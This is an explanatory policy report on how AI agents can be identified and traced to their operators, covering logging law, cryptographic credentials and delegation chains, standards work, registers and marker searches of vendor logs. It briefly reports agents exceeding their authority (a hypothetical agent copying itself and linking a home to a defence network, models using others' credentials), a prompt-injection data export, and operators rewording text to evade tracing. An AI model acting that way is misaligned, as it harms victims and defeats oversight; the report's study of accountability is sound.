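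### No identifier or log format to refer to

Financial regulators can require the Legal Entity Identifier of the firm behind a trade, a 20-character code, because the code and the organisations that issue it already exist. AI agents have no comparable identifier for a law to require. A law could order operators to "identify" their agents, but each company could then choose its own labels, and a hotel or a regulator would have no common way to check them.

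In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use the term "thin identification" for tying each AI action to a human principal. They compare it to the "know your customer" rules that make banks link transactions to identifiable people. In their invented example, a user lets an agent improve a home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI calls, some of the agents no longer exist. The one that approved the connection gave its name and build number, but no company recognises it. A rule requiring agents to state a name would not have solved this case, because nobody could check if the name was genuine.

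Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves the details of logging to technical standards, which had slipped to late 2026, according to a May 2026 article in Tech Policy Press. The article recommends that the standards committee address agents explicitly. Until it does, two operators can both comply with the Act and still produce logs that an investigator cannot match.

Singapore has tried to move ahead without legislation. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a voluntary guide for companies that build or use agents. It recommends that companies assess an agent's risks and limit what it can access before they deploy it, keep named people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what they need to know to use it responsibly. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a supervising agent,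 a user or a department, but acknowledges that today's identity systems, designed mainly for people, do not yet handle agents well.

A guide like this can change faster than a statute, and it lets companies try out practices that a later law could adopt. It suits a company that wants to control its own agents, but it creates no new duty to report to the authorities, and an operator that wants to stay hidden can ignore it. Companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

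### Few staff and many borders

The Omnibus gives evidence that supervisors were not ready. Its preamble cites the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules. The same law expands the AI Office's job to include supervising agents whose model and system come from the same company, as well as AI systems that form part of very large online platforms. It promises the Office "adequate resources" but gives no figure and leaves funding to the normal budget process.

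California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the SB 53 reports, mostly prepares for wildfires, earthquakes and floods. New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services. Both agencies would need people who can tell a dangerous failure from a routine one, but AI companies offer those people much higher pay.

Borders add to regulators' work. If the Lisbon customer had used ChatGPT Agent directly, the AI Office would be responsible, because OpenAI provides both the model and the agent. Since the travel company built its own agent on a rented model, a national authority is responsible instead, but it is not obvious which one. Article 73 sends incident reports to the country where the incident occurred, and an incident involving a booking made from Vienna for a hotel in Lisbon could count as having occurred in either country. The AI Office can enter a company's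 premises only if they are in the Union, so it has to rely on the company to hand over records held on a Californian server.

### Would existing powers be enough?

Many lawyers and officials doubt that agents need laws of their own. In 2023 four US agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in a joint statement that their existing powers apply to automated systems. Laws against deceiving customers still apply when a company does it through an agent, and a broker that trades through one still answers to its regulator. Prosecutors and agencies can demand documents, as the FTC did from AI developers in 2026, and harmed customers can sue.

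This view has some legal support. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law, AB 316, now bars companies that develop, modify or use an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously.

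These powers may well be enough when the company is well known, the victim can be identified and the loss is clear. They also have an advantage over new rules because they apply to every kind of agent, not only those with uses listed as high-risk. Requiring every booking agent to keep extensive logs would be expensive and would fill databases with private information about people who have done nothing wrong.

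But the passenger in the Air Canada case knew whose chatbot it was, because it was on the airline's website, and had kept a screenshot of the answer. The Lisbon hotel has neither that knowledge nor such a record. It could pursue the customer whose name is on the booking, and after the Ninth Circuit's ruling a US court might also regard the customer as the one who used the website. A claim against the customer could settle the bill without anyone learning whether the fault was in the model. Kolt concludes that existing agency law is not enough and that governing AI agents will take new technical and legal infrastructure.

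Sector supervision has a similar limit. A financial regulator can ask a broker for its records because brokers must register before trading. Nobody has to register before running an agent that books hotels or writes to strangers, so an authority often has no list of operators to ask.

Most of these powers also apply only after harm, when the evidence may be gone. Under the Omnibus, a national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. By then the developer may have deleted its copy of the records. The AI Office can order a company to preserve its data, but the authority's request must name the provider or deployer, and an authority with only the hotel's complaint would not know which company to name.

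## How can an AI agent be given an identity that others can check?

An authority could name the company if the Lisbon booking had arrived with a label that the hotel could check. The label has to be hard to fake, because any program can send text containing a well-known travel company's name. Web browsers deal with the same problem when they open a bank's site, and they use cryptographic keys and certificates to confirm that the site is genuine. Most proposals for agents reuse this technology but differ in what the label refers to and who vouches for it.

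### What should the identifier refer to?

"The agent that booked Lisbon" could mean any of five things:

- the model: one version of a developer's weights, which thousands of companies may use
- the agent product: the travel company's combination of model, scaffolding, instructions and tools
- the instance: the one copy that handled this customer's request
- the operator: the travel company
- the principal: the customer

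What an agent's ID should identify depends on how the ID will be used. A developer tracing a fault needs to know the model version. A hotel has to identify the specific instance if it wants to block a runaway agent, and the operator or the principal if it wants to be paid.

At its November 2026 meeting, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, discussed how to give AI agents identities that others can check. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports from the meeting that engineers have often confused the identity of a piece of software with that of one running copy. Flanagan adds that a service can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

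A hash of the model's weights can identify the model, but not a particular instance of it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string, so matching hashes show that two files contain the same model. But the copy that booked Lisbon and a copy that is buying concert tickets for someone else run on identical weights, so they have the same hash even though they have different instructions, tools and principals.

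The hotel also couldn't compute the hash itself, because the weights are on the developer's servers, so it would have to trust whoever reported the hash. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, criticise an earlier identity scheme for this weakness. The hash is only an entry in the agent's file, so an operator could list a well-tested model and run a different one. A hash can still be useful as one field in a larger record, but to single out an instance, the record needs something that other copies don't share. Most designs use a secret key.

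### How a checkable identity works

The basic mechanism has seven parts.

1. **Key pair.** When an instance starts, its software generates two mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private key secret and can show the public key to anyone. Another instance of the same model generates a different pair.
2. **Signature.** The software uses the private key to compute a signature for each message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. If someone changes "two nights" to "three nights" on the way, the signature no longer matches.
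3. **Credential.** A signature proves control of a key but doesn't reveal whose key it is. A credential is a signed statement that supplies this, for example "this public key belongs to a booking agent run by this travel company".
4. **Issuer.** Someone has to sign the credential. It could be the operator, a cloud host, a bank or a public body. The credential is worth only as much as the issuer's checks.
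5. **Verification.** The hotel checks the issuer's signature on the credential, using a public key it already trusts. It then checks the agent's signature on the booking, using the public key in the credential.
6. **Expiry.** The credential includes an end time. For an agent that exists for ten minutes, the credential can last ten minutes too.
7. **Revocation.** If a key leaks or an agent misbehaves, the issuer adds the credential to a public list of withdrawn ones, which the hotel can consult.

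Expiry and revocation partly substitute for each other. A hotel that checks an agent's credential entirely offline gets a quick answer, and the issuer doesn't learn where the agent is shopping. But the hotel may accept a credential that the issuer revoked a minute ago. A short expiry time limits the damage because the revoked credential soon stops working anyway.

Many agents today use crude credentials. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people sharing their own passwords with agents, and companies giving agents long-lived access keys. Most of these keys are "bearer" credentials, which work for anyone who holds them, and they often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. An existing standard, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties an access token to a key pair, so a thief who copies the token can't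 use it without the private key. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

### A permission to spend 500 euros

Suppose the Lisbon customer needs hiking boots and a rain jacket for the trip. The customer lets a personal shopping agent spend up to 500 euros in the next 24 hours. The agent asks a sub-agent to buy the boots, and the sub-agent finds a pair for 180 euros in an online shop that has never dealt with either agent. The shop wants to know whether the customer authorised the order.

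Two drafts submitted to the IETF show how this could work. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) describes a credential that lists the tools an agent may use and the limits on each. An agent allowed to delegate can derive a new credential from its own, with equal or narrower authority, without contacting the issuer. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) cryptographically links each credential to the one before it and sets out rules for checking the whole chain. The example below combines ideas from both.

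The customer approves the permission in a banking app, and the bank signs the first credential. The main agent signs the second.

| Field | First credential | Second credential |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | The customer's bank | The main agent |
| Principal | A number that only the bank can match to the customer | The same number |
| Holder | The main agent's public key | The sub-agent's public key |
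| Permitted action | Buy outdoor clothing and footwear | Buy footwear |
| Spending limit | 500 euros | 200 euros |
| Valid | 1 December, 10:00, to 2 December, 10:00 | 1 December, 10:30 to 12:30 |
| Further delegation | One more level | None |
| Link to parent | None | Hash of the first credential |
| Revocation | Address of the bank's list | The same address |

The sub-agent sends the shop both credentials with a signed order. The shop then makes seven checks:

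1. The bank's signature on the first credential is valid.
2. The main agent's signature on the second credential matches the public key in the first.
3. The hash in the second credential matches the first, so the two belong together.
4. The second credential allows nothing that the first does not, and the first permits another level of delegation.
5. Both credentials are within their dates, and neither is on the revocation list.
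6. The signature on the order matches the sub-agent's public key, so the sender is not someone who merely copied the credentials.
7. The order is for footwear and costs no more than the limit.

Together, the fourth and seventh checks require the order's price to be within the second credential's spending limit, and that limit to be within the first credential's (here, 180 ≤ 200 ≤ 500 euros). If the main agent had written 600 euros into the second credential, the signature would still be genuine, but the fourth check would fail. If the sub-agent tried to add a jacket, the seventh check would fail.

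None of these checks can enforce the total. The main agent could give three sub-agents 200 euros each. Each credential would be within the 500-euro limit, but together they would allow 600 euros. One sub-agent could also buy boots at two shops, since neither shop sees the other's orders. Someone has to keep a running count, and the bank is well placed to do it when it approves each payment. For actions that don't involve a payment, such as sending at most 50 messages, there may be no party that sees them all.

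The shop also has to recognise the bank's key. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, points out that when two organisations' agents meet, the organisations will generally have no prior agreement about the interaction. Shops already accept payments from thousands of banks through the card networks, which could distribute the banks' keys. If a new software company had signed the first credential instead, the shop could confirm the signature but would have little reason to rely on it.

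### Comparing the main designs

Engineers are working on several ways to build such a system. The designs differ mainly in who vouches for the agent.

| Design | Who vouches | What the hotel or shop learns | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated authorisation (OAuth) | The service that issues the token, after the user consents | Who delegated and which application acts | Weak checks on long chains |
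| Workload identity | The operator or its cloud host | Which running program is calling | Says little about the principal |
| Signed web requests | The operator, through a public key it publishes | Which company's agent sent the request | No statement of what the customer allowed |
| Decentralised identifiers | Whoever signs the attached credentials | That the sender controls a key, plus any signed claims | Anyone can create an identifier |
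| Verifiable LEI | An issuer within the LEI system | Which registered organisation is responsible | Does not identify private customers |

**OAuth** has the advantage of already being in wide use. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) says the standard is nearly two decades old and supports many of the buttons that let people sign in to one service with an account from another. It was designed for applications, and agents often use it badly. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a blog post by the security company Darinor, explains that when an agent uses its user's own token, every system it reaches records the user as the actor. A 2020 extension called token exchange avoids this by identifying both the person who delegated and the agent that acts in one token. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token carry a detailed permission, such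 as permission to spend a specific sum, instead of a general right to buy.

Token exchange can also list earlier agents in a chain, but only for information. It does not ensure that each step narrows the permission. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), also a draft submitted to the IETF, describes an attack that came to light in February 2026. A compromised intermediary presents tokens from two different delegations and receives a properly signed token for a chain that never existed. The link to the parent credential in the boots example should expose this mixing. The draft also points out that OAuth expects applications to register in advance, which an agent that exists for a few minutes can't do.

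**Workload identity** comes from cloud computing, where "workload" means a running program. The infrastructure checks where a program is running and gives it a short-lived credential, so nobody has to store a password in it. SPIFFE is a widely used version, and the IETF's WIMSE group is extending the approach across different systems. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies workload identity to agents and combines it with OAuth. Its co-authors include people from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity company Okta. According to API Evangelist's summary, each agent has exactly one identifier, and OAuth handles delegation.

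*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft written with engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI, addresses the registration problem. The platform that hosts the agents gives each one an identifier that it never reuses, so an investigator who found an identifier in an old booking would know that it referred to only one agent. Another company sets up its systems once to trust that platform, and can then recognise agents it has never seen before. The draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf and leaves agents acting for a user to other standards.

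**Signed web requests** are the simplest option for the Lisbon hotel. The operator publishes a public key at a known web address, and its agent signs each request it sends to a website. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already does this. The hotel would learn which company to contact, a large improvement on a label that anyone can copy. It would not learn who the customer was or that the budget was 1,500 euros.

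**Decentralised identifiers** don't need a central registrar. An agent's software creates the identifier from its own public key, and the identifier leads to a document with the keys needed to check the agent's signatures. Ramil and colleagues argue that this suits agents because agents can be copied and retired at machine speed, on platforms that don't trust one another. But anyone can create a thousand identifiers at almost no cost, and an identifier on its own shows only that the same key holder has returned. A hotel dealing with the agent also needs credentials from an issuer it trusts, such as a statement from a company register.

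W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) record a demonstration of one such system by Vouched, an identity company. Its framework, MCP-I, combines agent identities with delegation credentials and produces an audit trail. Companies in this market sell "Know Your Agent" checks, named after banks' "know your customer" rules. A typical check covers who is behind an agent and what that person or firm has authorised. There is no common legal standard for passing one, so a hotel would have to find out what each seller verifies.

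**The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (LEI)** starts from the organisation. A firm's LEI is public, so anyone can copy it into a message. The verifiable version adds a digital credential that only the firm can use. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the system, approves the issuers that check and sign individual organisations' credentials. An organisation can then sign credentials for those who act in its name.

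GLEIF is now applying this to agents. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a GLEIF paper that presents verified organisational identity as a basis for trusting agents that make payments. In the Lisbon case, the hotel could follow a chain of signatures from the booking agent to the travel company, and from there to an entry in a worldwide register. The customer, as a private person, would have no LEI. Many small firms would also lack one, since most companies outside finance have never needed it.

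The designs can be combined. A travel company could identify its running agents through its cloud host, prove its own identity with a verifiable LEI and use OAuth for each customer's permission. The verifiable LEI and signed requests would be most useful to a regulator trying to establish whose agent it was, while a delegation credential would show what the agent was allowed to do.

### How far the standards have got

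NIST opened its work in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking industry basic questions, including how agents differ from other software and what information must accompany an agent's identity. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

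NIST followed up with *Back to the Future* in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October. The August post treats agent identity as an old problem in a new setting. It concludes that companies can already do a great deal with OAuth, SPIFFE and short-lived, narrowly limited tokens, and that the main danger is that they won't use them. NIST is more concerned about consumer agents, because a business has little control over how a customer's agent is identified and may mistake it for a person if the customer has given it a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

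The NIST project has a narrower aim than its title suggests. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project does not set out to identify external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages might. It would help the travel company keep track of its own agents, but it would not yet help the hotel identify an unknown agent from outside, which is the problem regulators most need solved.

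The IETF has dozens of proposals, but anyone can submit a draft, and a draft has no standing until a working group adopts it. The IETF's status page shows that a group has adopted the paper by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. Work on the basic credential for workloads is further along. IETF notes from July show that it was in the group's final round of comments and that the editors hoped to finish before November.

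Work on delegation across several companies is at a much earlier stage. In May, engineers from Ericsson, Microsoft and the German research institute Fraunhofer proposed an IETF effort called AUDIT. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) sets out the aim of creating common formats that connect what a user wanted, who delegated to whom, which permissions applied and what happened. The IETF declined the request on 6 July but gave AUDIT a session at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda described this session as a preliminary meeting, not a working group, and ruled out presentations of draft solutions. Participants spent most of the time on use cases and on what a future group should cover.

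*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) illustrates the need with a case close to the Lisbon one. A user asks for a cheap flight, and the user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Credentials could establish which three agents took part, but not which of them made the mistake. Finding that out requires connected records from all three companies.

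Agreement on scope may take time. At a July session on how agents should communicate, participants supported forming a working group but rejected the scope the organisers had proposed, according to the IETF's minutes. A legislature requiring agent identifiers in early 2027 could refer to established parts such as OAuth or the LEI, but it would find no finished standard for the whole chain from customer to sub-agent.

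### What a valid identifier does not prove

An agent can have a valid credential and still behave badly. If the Lisbon agent had signed every request, the hotel would have known whom to contact, but the customer would still have received a bill for 2,600 euros.

A valid credential also does not show that the agent is free from outside influence. Darinor gives the example of an agent that reads hostile instructions on a web page and exports a company's customer list. If the agent uses an employee's token, the logs show a legitimate export by that employee. Giving the agent its own identity would correct the log, but the export would still go through, because the agent had permission to make it.

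Someone other than the rightful holder may also present a credential. When OpenAI's models used other people's credentials during the Hugging Face incident, a simple identity check would have pointed to those people. Tying credentials to private keys makes such theft harder if the intruder can't also reach the keys.

It can also be unclear which model an agent is running. SPIFFE can confirm that a program runs on a particular machine, but not which weights it uses, as Ramil and colleagues note. An operator could earn a good reputation with a careful model and then secretly switch to a cheaper or malicious one. Ramil and colleagues propose comparing an agent's measured behaviour with what its declared model should produce, and prove that this detects tampering under certain assumptions. This is a sensible addition, though a substitute that behaves differently only in rare situations could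 be hard to detect.

Even the customer's approval is weaker evidence than it looks. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people click "allow" without reading because an agent asks for permission too often. In the boots example, the bank's signature would prove that the customer approved 500 euros in the app, but not that they understood the request.

Finally, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the permission had the right to do so. For instance, an employee might authorise an agent to sign contracts that the employee had no authority to sign.

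### Would a register of agents help?

A register would connect an agent's identifier to a person or company that can be held legally responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues want an independent legal register that ties every AI system to one or more identified legal persons. Machine-readable legal terms would govern what each agent may do, and software would check them as the agent acts. Withdrawing an agent's registration would end its authority, a mechanism they call a "legal kill switch". They see a role for governments in setting up the register and discuss making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. The open questions they list include the register's governance, its basis in legislation and practical testing.

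Registering every instance would be impractical, because most would have stopped running before anyone looked them up. It makes more sense to register operators and their agent products, and to let each operator sign credentials for its own instances. An investigator would then use the register to find the travel company and ask it which instance handled the booking. The register would need few entries and would hold no information about customers, but investigators would depend on each operator to keep records of what its instances did.

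A government running the agent register could check entries against its company register and punish false ones, but its powers stop at the border, and the Lisbon booking crossed several. A government register that named principals as well as operators would also raise privacy concerns. AI companies, cloud hosts or card networks could start sooner, and technology vendors already sell registers for the agents inside a single company. But a firm that competes with the agents it registers would have a reason to obstruct them. The LEI system is a compromise between the two, in which one foundation oversees many issuers in different countries. It looks like the best starting point for companies. For people who run their own agents, a bank or a national digital identity service could vouch for them without revealing their names to every shop.

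Getting operators to join the register may be harder than building it. The Amazon case showed why some operators prefer to be hard to trace, so a voluntary register would mainly attract companies that want to be recognised.

Several measures could change this. Banks and shops could refuse unregistered agents, or accept them only for small purchases. A legislature could make registration more attractive by limiting when websites may turn registered agents away. It could also hold operators of unregistered agents liable for harm without proof of fault, or require registration and fine operators that don't comply. Firms obtained LEIs largely because financial regulators demanded them, which suggests that goodwill alone won't get enough operators to register their agents.

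Each measure has drawbacks. Fees and paperwork are a bigger burden for a student who has built a useful agent than for Google. If every shop refuses unregistered agents, whoever controls the register controls access to much of the economy. And fraudsters can register shell companies, just as they open bank accounts in other people's names.

Identity checks could reasonably begin with agents that make payments, because banks and card companies already check their customers and can stop a transaction. This would cover the Lisbon travel company but not an agent like the one on OpenClaw that published an attack on a volunteer programmer, since an agent doesn't need a bank to post an article.

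## How can an agent that does not identify itself be traced to its operator?

Some agents carry no credentials, and a fraudster's agent may carry stolen ones, so an investigator has to trace the operator from what the agent did. If the agent runs on a rented model, the vendor that hosts the model usually logs the text that goes in and out under each customer's account. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to find the agent's session in that log.

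### Marking what the agent reads

An agent has to pass what it reads to its model. If someone puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, the marker should turn up in the vendor's log under the operator's account. Suppose an agent is writing to pensioners to trick them out of their savings. The method would have four steps:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
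2. That body continues the conversation in the victim's place, slips in a marker, such as the invented reference code RMA-7T4Q19, and notes the time.
3. It sends the marker and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
4. Each vendor searches its own logs for that window and lists the sessions that contain the marker, along with the accounts behind them. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or pass the details on for a legal investigation.

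When an agent doesn't accept messages, investigators have to guess where it will go next, such as the next computer on a network it is attacking, and plant a marker there that records when something reads it. If they guess wrong, the agent never reads the marker, but nobody else comes under suspicion.

Any string that is unique within the time window can serve as a marker. The Lisbon hotel's booking number might be enough, if the agent read it on the confirmation page. But this works only if the vendor still has the log. A marker might also have shortened the five days before OpenAI named itself in the Hugging Face case, if OpenAI had searched the logs from its internal tests as well as those from its customers.

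An operator can try to avoid detection by having other software reword everything before it reaches the vendor, which would destroy a reference code. To counter this, the researchers designed markers based on meaning instead of exact words, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech or the purpose of a web page. Each is common on its own, so the investigators secretly pick a combination, for example five from a list of thirty. The vendor reports a match if it finds enough of the five in one session. An operator who knows the list still does not know which five were picked, and removing all thirty would also remove information the agent needs.

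### Detection and error rates

The researchers tested the method in three settings. The first used 200,000 synthetic conversations of twelve turns each. In the second, they marked 10,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and left about 200,000 others unmarked for comparison. In the third, a small agent tried to break into fifteen practice websites.

When operators were not hiding, a search for exact codes found every one that the researchers had placed in a conversation or in a practice website's responses. Codes in ordinary web pages sometimes did not reach the model, because many agents strip or summarise a page first.

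The markers based on meaning were less precise. The table shows results for combinations of five properties. In "targeted rewriting", the operator knows the whole list of properties and replaces every one it finds.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
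| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Break-in attempts | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting defeated most of the searches in conversations, but with nine properties instead of five, the vendor still found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, and a scam agent that loses that much detail will be less effective. The operator could also drop every conversation that looks like it might contain a marker, but in one test this meant dropping 84% of ordinary conversations.

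These results come from laboratory tests, not a vendor's real logs. The marked web pages and break-in sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The false-match rate for break-ins is based on only 150 sessions. The method also depends on the vendor searching its logs honestly.

### Why small error rates matter

Suppose a search wrongly matches one in every million unmarked sessions. A vendor that searches 100 million sessions will get 100 wrong leads and at most one right one. An investigator who picked an account from those leads at random would have about a 1% chance of finding the right operator.

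None of the markers that rely on meaning came close to an error rate as low as one in a million. For conversations, the strictest reported setting wrongly matched 0.2% of unmarked sessions and missed about a fifth of marked ones. At that rate, 100 million unmarked sessions would produce 200,000 false leads.

This is why the time window has to be narrow. If 10,000 sessions were active in the minutes around the marked message, the same error rate would give about 20 wrong leads, few enough for the vendor's staff to review. If the agent were then sent a second marker with a new combination while the same accounts were active, and the errors were independent, one wrong account would match both markers in every 25 investigations on average. The errors may not be independent, however, since a customer whose agent has similar conversations every day could match twice.

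The researchers intend the list as a starting point for human review and want thresholds to depend on the consequences of a mistake. A vendor might reasonably look more closely at 21 accounts to find one scammer, but giving the police 21 names would be much harder to justify.

### When the operator runs the model privately

The marker method also works for an open-weight model if the operator rents it from a hosting service, which keeps accounts and logs like any other vendor. The method fails when the operator downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, because no outside company receives the text. *Who Owns This Agent?* leaves such agents out of its scope.

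The researchers argue that hosted models still matter most, because criminals want the best models too. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who combined it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. But abuse of hosted models is more likely to be discovered, since the vendor can see it. If tracing through vendors works well, other groups will have a reason to run their own models.

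Investigators then have to fall back on ordinary evidence:

- **Payment trails.** If the agent bought something, a bank or card company knows whose account paid. The Lisbon hotel has a card to start from. This doesn't help if the card was stolen or the agent never paid for anything.
- **Cloud customer checks.** Large models need powerful chips, which many operators rent. A cloud host knows who pays for a server, and if it has checked the customer's identity, it can supply a name. A smaller model may run on a computer the operator owns.
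- **Network evidence.** A website can record the internet address a request came from, and an internet provider can often match that address to a subscriber. Operators can hide by sending their traffic through other people's machines.

The researchers consider such methods good enough for a single incident but too slow for many, because each case needs its own investigation across several organisations. An authority facing thousands of complaints about privately run agents would have to choose which to pursue.

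### Finding the person or telling the AIs apart

Everything so far concerns "thin" identification, Arbel and colleagues' term for tying an AI's action to a human. They argue that the law will also need to hold AI agents themselves to account, because people can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do. That requires "thick" identification, which distinguishes agents from one another. Similarly, if a shop employee commits a murder for private reasons, the law punishes the employee, because punishing only the shop would do little to prevent the next murder.

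It is hard to say where one AI agent ends and another begins. An agent that starts 17 copies of itself could count as one agent or as 18. Arbel and colleagues think the answer depends on the agents' goals, and explain this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty does will never deter Betty, so the law would have to treat the twins as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing only the guilty one won't work, and the law would have to treat them as one.

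One proposed remedy is the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public register would list its owners and cryptographic keys. Whatever an AI did with the company's digital certificate would count as the company's act, so a court would not have to work out which copy of the AI acted. Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could hold them personally liable in cases such as fraud.

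Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to sort AIs into coherent agents without anyone having to inspect the AIs' goals. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue its goals. A managing AI that gave control to an AI with different goals would risk losing both, so it should share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that shared control with the wrong AIs would run out of money and disappear.

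This also answers Kolt's point that money does not motivate a program. Under this theory, an AI doesn't have to value money, as long as it can recognise that a fine would make its task harder. Whether agents will behave this way is an empirical question, but the case for it rests mainly on economic reasoning and a comparison with ordinary firms.

Like any voluntary register, A-corps would miss agents that hide. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require certificates for economically significant actions and to make businesses check them. They do not expect the market to achieve this alone, because someone hit by an AI-driven car cannot check a certificate beforehand, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with.

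Thin identification is enough for most of the cases regulators face now. The Lisbon hotel needs to find someone who can pay the bill, and it doesn't matter how many AIs took part in the booking.

### What tracing reveals about people

Tools that trace harmful agents can also expose the people using harmless ones. Flanagan points out that an agent's requests can reveal more than web browsing does. A browsing history might show that someone visited several airlines' websites, while instructions to an agent might show that the person needs a flight that suits a medical condition, has little money and is going to a job interview they need to keep secret from their current employer.

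Flanagan worries most about identifiers that let different companies combine what they know about a user. A shop, a clinic and an estate agency might each learn only a little from an AI agent's visit. If the agent shows all three the same identifier, they can link their records, and one of them may know the user's name. The details that a service demands before trusting an agent may also reveal who the user is.

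A government could misuse marker searches by marking a web page about a banned religion or a leaked document, then asking vendors whose agents had read it. To prevent this, *Who Owns This Agent?* would have vendors accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, and limit and record those requests. These safeguards depend on the rules about who counts as authorised. The method also gives vendors a reason to keep everyone's conversations for longer, including those of people who aren't suspected of anything.

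### Splitting the link between agent and person

One reply to the privacy objection is to ensure that no single organisation can connect an agent to a person. China has built a national system on this principle, as part of a wider effort to organise how agents work together. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) reports that seven national standards released in June cover how agents identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and use outside tools. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) compares the new identifiers to identity cards.

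*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes the split system, which it calls "split-knowledge binding". A person first proves their identity, partly through a face check, to a service of the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number for the person but not their name. The center links that number to the public key of each agent the person registers and issues the agent a credential. A shop can then confirm that a verified person registered the agent without learning who that person is.

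| Who | What they know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's name and reference number | Which agents the person has |
| State Information Center | The reference number and the agents linked to it | The person's name |
| Shop or website | The agent's identifier, and that a verified person is behind it | The reference number and the name |

To trace an agent, a legal authority first orders the center to reveal the reference number, then orders the ministry to reveal whose number it is. Only the authority ever holds both pieces of information. A thief who broke into either database would get only half of the link between the agent and its operator, and shops would have no names to leak or sell.

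The design protects people much better from companies than from the state. Both bodies belong to the same government, which can compel them, and no technical barrier stops an improper request. The system's builders admit this, and also that a cryptographic design, in which several key holders must cooperate to recover a name, would resist abuse better. They didn't choose it because it would have meant rebuilding the national identity service. They add that the state would probably appoint the key holders anyway.

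There are other weaknesses:

- The center can see all of one person's agents as a single profile, though without a name.
- A person passes the identity check only once, so a paid stand-in could register any number of agents for someone else.
- Sub-agents can share their parent's key, in which case a trace can't show which of them acted.
- On a formal request from authorised government agencies, the center can cut off a person's agents. The builders have not settled which agencies qualify or how the person could appeal.

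The paper's lead author runs a company that helped build the platform and owns a share of the venture that operates it. The team wrote the paper before the public launch, which it expected in the third quarter of 2026, so the paper contains no evidence of how the system works in use. Registration is voluntary under the law the paper describes, though services can require a credential.

### Who may order the link revealed?

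The three proposals give different people the power to start a trace. Under the marker method, a platform's abuse team could request a search, though releasing a customer's details might still require legal process. Arbel and colleagues compare their scheme to a credit card, where the bank knows the holder's name but discloses it to the shop only if legal process compels it to. In the Chinese system, only judicial and law-enforcement authorities can obtain the name, so a victim who wants to sue must first persuade them to act.

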